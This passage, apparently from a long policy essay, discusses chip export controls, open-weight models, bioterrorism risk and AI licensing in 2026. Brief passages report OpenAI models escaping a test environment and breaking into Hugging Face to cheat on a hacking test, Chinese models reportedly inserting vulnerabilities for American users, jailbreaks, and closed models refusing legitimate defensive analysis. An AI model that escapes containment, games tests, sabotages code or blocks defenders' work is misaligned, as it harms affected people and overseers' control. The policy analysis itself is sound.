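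The senators reached the opposite conclusion to The Economist. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted the door to China "slammed shut". He also complained that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Economist had described the same loophole 19 months earlier.

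### Does the ban only help Huawei?

Huang has long argued that blocking sales would make Chinese chipmakers catch up faster. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, likewise blamed export controls for pushing China to build its own hardware. The Economist's business column also warned that if Huawei had the Chinese market to itself, it could build a rival to Nvidia's whole system of chips and software and then export it. Bernstein, a broker, estimated that Chinese suppliers would capture 60% of the country's $26bn spending on AI chips in 2025. American firms had over 80% of the market a few years earlier.

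America also gives up considerable sales. The column estimated that lifting the H20 ban could bring Nvidia $10bn-15bn in 2025, around a tenth of its previously forecast revenue. But that would hardly justify the sales to anyone who accepts the comparison with nuclear weapons.

The claim about Huawei is more serious, because if it is right the ban defeats its own purpose. Asia Times (2026) replied that China had been trying to build its own supply chain for over a decade, and that its companies would buy every Chinese chip they could get and American ones as well. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 supports the first point. It restricted imports of H200s that America was willing to sell, so it evidently wanted its own industry with or without a ban. The second point holds for Chinese companies but not for their government, which was prepared to leave them short of chips. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration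 or Autonomy?*, describe a debate among Chinese commentators over whether to buy the American chips at all.

China wants its own chip industry, but its chipmakers lack the high-bandwidth memory that large models need, cutting-edge chipmaking tools, and access to the best factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips. In January 2025 The Economist expected China to make up for poor hardware by using more of it. The controls on chipmaking tools make that difficult, and they may matter more in the long run than any decision about the H20.

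There is good evidence that Chinese labs are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's boss, and Li Qiang, China's premier, have named the chip controls as a constraint. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3. Oren Cass, chief economist at American Compass, a conservative think-tank, says China's share of AI computing power fell from 33% to 14% after October 2022, while America's rose from 51% to 74%.

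These are shares of an input, however. In December 2025 The Economist judged China to be "neck and neck" with America in software, a remarkable result for a country with a fraction of America's chips. Efficient engineering like DeepSeek's explains part of it. The controls have clearly reduced China's computing power and limit how many customers its companies can serve. It is much less clear how far they have held back China's best models.

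DeepSeek's move to Huawei shows both how far Chinese chips have come and how long it has taken. According to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Chinese chipmakers in June 2026 were doing well at inference (running finished models) but struggling with training, which is harder. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that the Shenzhen government said that month that 1,000 of Huawei's 910C chips had handled post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training run, for a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

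Liang wanted to go further, telling investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November, industry sources told a Chinese newspaper that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) names the Ascend 950 as the main chip.

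On December 1st DeepSeek also gave away DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Huawei's chips. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) explains that most such software is tuned for Nvidia's platform, CUDA, and is slow and costly to adapt, so the release should make it easier for other companies to switch. Huang had warned that Chinese developers would start to optimise their models for domestic chips, and DeepSeek is doing so. But if V5 is trained on schedule, it will come five years after the first controls. For The Economist's purposes, a delay of that length matters a great deal if superintelligence is close, but not very much if it is decades away.

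### How close is superintelligence?

Brookings, a think-tank in Washington, published the case for loosening the controls if superintelligence is not imminent. It argued that tight controls make sense if AI is about to leap ahead, because a rival would find the technology hard to imitate quickly. But if progress levels off, America gives up sales and influence to protect a lead that China will close anyway. This is a good objection to The Economist's January 2025 leader, which treated superintelligence as possible without estimating how likely it was. Judging by the models of 2026, including Mythos, progress does not appear to be levelling off. That strengthens the case for controls, though it does not prove that whoever reaches superintelligence first will be impossible to catch.

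Minton Beddoes put a version of this question to Dario Amodei, the boss of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the boss of Google DeepMind, in a session she chaired at Davos in January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. She asked whether models would "close the loop", meaning improve themselves, and create a winner-takes-all threshold, or whether AI would be a more normal technology in which followers could catch up. Hassabis said AI was definitely not a normal technology, but he did not know whether the loop would close fully. He kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of AI with all of a human's cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Amodei thought it could take as little as a year or two.

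She then said American policy was to go as fast as possible "but then sell chips to China", and asked Amodei what should be done about the geopolitical risks. He replied that not selling the chips was one of the biggest things America could do to gain time to handle the technology. When he said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline, she pointed out that he could just slow down. He answered that he couldn't while adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If America didn't sell the chips, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work that out.

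Minton Beddoes also asked Amodei about the administration's argument that selling chips binds China into American supply chains. He compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing had made the casings. She asked as a moderator, and her questions do not commit The Economist to a position. Amodei's company competes with cheap Chinese models and would gain if their makers ran short of chips.

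Amodei's argument nevertheless differs from the paper's. The Economist wanted to stop China from winning the race, while he wanted a big enough lead that the Americans could slow down. A chip ban can provide that lead, but it does not make American companies use the time for safety.

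## Open-weight models and who should control access

An American lead makes the world safer only if America can keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, which is hard once anyone can download a capable model. In 2024 The Economist played down this problem and argued that open models did more good than harm. In May 2026 it asked governments to limit access to any model that might help a bioterrorist. Two months later it opposed permanently restricting access to America's most advanced models.

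### From free software to bioterrorism

The 2024 piece, which seems from its form to be a leader, appears in Italian on the blog of Beppe Grillo, a comedian turned politician. It probably dates from November, because it mentions news from November 1st that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for military use. The Economist accepted that terrorists and criminals could remove an open model's safeguards, but thought critics exaggerated the danger, since the information needed to build a biological weapon was already on the internet. It also cited Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's boss, who argued that well-designed open AI should help defenders more than attackers. Chinese models were often as good as Meta's, so America's rivals had little need of Llama.

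The Economist based its case for openness on open-source software, which runs much of the web and lets programmers test and improve one another's code. It also hoped that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few Californian companies. It expected closed models to remain necessary for sensitive uses and at the frontier, but wanted governments to let open ones thrive under uniform safety rules.

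The Economist also printed a guest essay, *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*, in which Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, doubted that the lessons of open-source software apply so easily to AI. He accepted that people learn from published weights but set that benefit against the risk of misuse, which grows with a model's abilities. "At some point, that risk is clearly too great," he wrote. The two positions are closer than they look, because The Economist was judging the models of 2024 and Lessig was warning about later ones.

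By May 2026 The Economist thought that point was near. It reported in *The world must stop AI from empowering bioterrorists* that Mythos had solved a third of the hardest data problems that a group of biology experts had compiled, including some that no human who tried them could solve. Public models still seemed to give novices little practical help in a laboratory. Anthropic warned that Mythos might soon help them more. Nobody had tested its practical abilities, so it might already have been able to.

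The Economist could no longer rely on either reassurance from 2024, at least for biology. It matters less that information is already on the internet if a model can guide a beginner through work that used to take years of training. The paper also could not count on AI to favour the defender, because nobody can patch the human body the way programmers can quickly fix software. A single engineered virus might kill billions before anyone learned from the mistake.

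The Economist judged all the existing safeguards too weak. In one study, 90% of novices got models to answer virology questions that the models should have refused. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a capable model may work out what is missing. The paper favoured having sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers, but no government can watch every laboratory. It hoped for scientific advances, such as a way to find and disable the parts of a model that handle dangerous biology. Until then, it wanted governments to limit access to such models, especially open ones, because nobody can recall them or monitor their use.

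The study of novices is also evidence against closed models, because people can use prompts to get past a refusal without access to the weights. But a company that runs a closed model at least has a chance to notice the attempt and cut the user off.

### The three weeks without Fable

On June 12th 2026 America's government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from Fable and Mythos. The Economist reported that the government acted because of a claim that somebody had "jailbroken" a model, or tricked it into performing a harmful task. Anthropic decided it could comply only by withdrawing Fable from everyone, so Americans lost access too.

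A licensing system now existed in practice, although the White House had insisted ten days earlier that a new executive order on AI did not create one. OpenAI said on June 26th that it would offer its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a handful of "trusted partners", after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly warned it not to release the model without approval. The same day the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with about 100 American firms and institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, could use Sol but not Mythos 5. On June 30th the Commerce Department abruptly lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic adjusted its safeguards.

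The episode bore out a worry from January, when The Economist (2026) wrote in the leader *Chinese AI is a risk for Europe. So is shunning it* that an order limiting American AI firms' business in Europe no longer seemed unthinkable. In its June cover leader, the paper concluded that everyone now knew Washington could decide who may use the world's most important technology.

An order meant to keep Fable, a powerful model, under control sent business to open-weight models, which nobody controls. According to The Economist's July report on Chinese rivals, the loss of Fable prompted many companies to examine how much they depended on a single lab and to experiment with open-weight models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that many had already prepared to switch to Chinese ones if the disruption continued.

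### An industry body, with politicians at a distance

*America should not imprison frontier AI* appeared days after the ban ended. The Economist called a permanent block on advanced models unworkable because it expected Chinese labs to catch up within a year. Even if Washington outlawed China's open-weight models and penalised people abroad for using them, the labs could still survive on China's huge domestic market.

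The Economist also thought a block was undesirable. The intelligence that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful, and the few people with access would gain great power over everybody else. If regulators held back several generations of models and then released them, society would have to absorb years of progress at once. The Economist thought people would adapt far better to gradual improvement.

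The Economist proposed formalising what the labs were already starting to do. Elected leaders would decide how much risk to tolerate, then leave specialists to evaluate each new model against that standard. Trusted institutions would get each model before the public did. Governments have some of the necessary expertise, in AISI and America's Centre for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but companies have more. The paper therefore suggested an industry body overseen by government, as in finance and electric power.

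The model from finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry group that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed much the same thing in July, and The Economist called his idea "similar to our own thoughts". Anthropic and OpenAI preferred a government agency, and only Anthropic wanted the government to be able to veto releases. The Economist therefore sided with Google against the company that sponsors its videos.

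An industry body would know the technology, but its members would be judging their own products and those of their rivals. If the May leader is right about biology, a bad decision about a model could do far more harm than a bad decision about a stockbroker, which costs his clients money. The government overseer would therefore need the power to say no. The July leader did not explain what should happen to a model that fails its evaluation.

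Members of Congress have been clearer about who should control access. Three major proposals were under consideration in December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. All three give officials the role that The Economist wanted to give to industry. They would also be slow to take effect, with most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, starting only after 18 months.

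### Do the May and July leaders fit together?

In May The Economist wrote that models able to guide a bioterrorist would "never be safe in public hands". In July it wanted a release process that ends with public access. These positions are compatible for a closed American model, because evaluators could hold it back until its developer had found a safeguard that works. The public could then use a version without the dangerous ability. Fable, a guarded version of Mythos, is a rough attempt at this.

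The Economist's two editorials are in tension over Chinese open-weight models. In May the paper argued that governments should restrict open models above all others. In July it accepted that America could not keep Chinese ones out of circulation. If both claims are true, restrictions on Mythos delay a terrorist's access to a similar model but do not prevent it.

AISI has tried to measure the delay. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), researchers tested open-weight models on hacking, looked for the earlier closed models that had performed about as well, and counted the months between release dates. They used two kinds of test:

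- **Short tasks.** Across 70 problems in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it.
- **Long attacks.** In a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

The gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence, because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The results cover only hacking and cannot be applied to biology. They also do not show how soon an open model will match the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

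Kimi K3 does not seem to have closed the gap. AISI and CAISI tested it together and found that it was the best open-weight model at hacking but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

A delay of a few months helps more in some fields than in others. Companies with access to Mythos can use it to find and fix holes in their software before criminals get an equally good model, which is a strong argument for staggered release. By the paper's own reasoning, the same delay helps much less in biology, because there may be no equivalent of a software patch. A few months might be enough to make DNA sellers check their customers, but are unlikely to be enough for the breakthroughs in fundamental science that The Economist said were necessary.

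### Ban Chinese models, or test everyone's?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations would try to lengthen the delay. In an interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), he argued that America already bans Chinese cars and routers on security grounds and should do the same with Chinese models. He is particularly worried about code, because AI is on course to write most of the world's software. He cites evidence that Chinese models are more likely to insert vulnerabilities when the context suggests they are working for American officials. Developers could try to train this out of an open-weight model, but they could not confirm by inspecting the weights that they had succeeded.

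McGuire's ban would stop American companies from buying access to Chinese models from their makers, stop American cloud providers from hosting them, and forbid anyone in the world to run them on American chips. Individuals who downloaded a model would not go to jail, and American open-weight models would be exempt. He also thinks a bigger lead would let America regulate its own labs without fear of being overtaken. Dario Amodei makes a similar argument for chip controls.

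In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees made a narrower proposal, which The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. They warned that removing Chinese models would take years once companies had come to rely on them.

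These are reasonable answers to the risk of bad code in American systems, but they do little about the bioterrorist, because a criminal in another country could still get the weights. The rule on chips in McGuire's plan might hinder him. K3 has 2.8trn parameters and will not run on a laptop, so most people who want to misuse it must rent powerful hardware, almost all of it American. The cost will not deter them, since AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, against about $85 with Opus. Checks by cloud companies on who rents their chips, and for what, would be a more promising obstacle, but neither the May nor the July leader discussed them.

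A ban would also take useful tools away from defenders. In July 2026 some OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a hacking test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and did in hours what would usually take days. The Economist had this kind of benefit in mind in 2024, when it thought openness would favour defenders.

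The technology industry made a similar case in an open letter that month. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) points out that open-source software now supports most of the internet and that America's armed forces use it. OpenAI and Google backed the letter. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei said his company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

Anthropic and its critics do agree that all sufficiently capable models should face safety tests. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) would allow any model, open or closed, into the American market if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Regulators could later withdraw a model if they found a new flaw. China would have little basis for calling this unfair, because its own regulators already vet foreign and domestic models before the public may use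 them.

Equal testing suits The Economist's principles better than a ban because it judges a model by what it can do and follows from the uniform safety rules that the paper wanted in 2024. An industry body could run the tests. But a Chinese lab might publish its weights before anyone in America had examined them. Failing the test would then keep the model out of American businesses without removing copies that people had already downloaded. Chinese labs that want American customers would have a reason to submit their models early, but only the Chinese government can force them to.

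### Beijing's choice

According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters reported in early July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreigners' access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release. Nine days after that report, China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged open-source AI in a speech and also called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure.

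Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this to mean that Beijing has not decided. It could stop the releases at any time, so it evidently did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, since it already watches the Chinese internet closely, but a threat to Chinese computer systems might.

On October 16th Beijing published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They cover models with restricted technology that are deployed abroad, but exempt access through a developer's online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners might then be able to rent a top Chinese model but not download it. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the strongest models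 as a target. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Z.ai was still giving its weights away a few days later, as that headline indicates.

The draft is a weaker safeguard than it may sound. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who say that companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules, and that the aim is to prevent the outflow of core technology. A government trying to protect trade secrets will not necessarily hold back the models that would most help a terrorist. Still, a strict version of the draft would do much of what The Economist asked for in May. It would also deprive users abroad of new models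 that nobody can switch off, which is much of what the newspaper likes about open weights.

The July column *America's quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution*, apparently from The Economist, predicted this turn. It says that if openness ever clashes with security or political power, China's leaders "will choose control in an instant", and gives this as a reason for other countries not to depend on Chinese AI. It does not mention that the same preference for control might make Beijing willing to cooperate in keeping dangerous models off the internet.

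The Economist has wanted America and China to talk about AI, but has not expected much. Before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, The Economist's *The Trump-Xi summit will expose a dysfunctional duo* (2026) argued that the two governments should lead on risks such as biosecurity, as America and the Soviet Union once did on nuclear arms. The newspaper feared that both leaders saw co-operation as a trap. In a report that month, The Economist (2026) quoted an expert who thought that real momentum would come only after "a tragic accident", as it did for nuclear safety after Chernobyl. Waiting for an accident is alarming if the first one is a pandemic.

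None of this fully addresses the gap between the May and July leaders. In its May leader, The Economist asked "governments" to restrict open models and did not mention China. In mid-July, in what appears to be its latest leader on the subject, it said that America and China should ideally agree on rules but that time was short. It reported Hassabis's view that the rest of the world would sign up if America acted alone, and added that "he may be right". He may be right about companies that need American customers, but the paper did not say why Beijing would hold back weights at America's request or what America might offer in return.

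Mr Trump and Mr Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Mr Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Neither phrase obliges anyone to keep a model's weights private. Hedlin (2026) suggests in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a firmer deal is difficult partly because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule restricting them would hurt China a great deal and America very little. He thinks America would be more persuasive if it had frontier open-weight models of its own to restrict.
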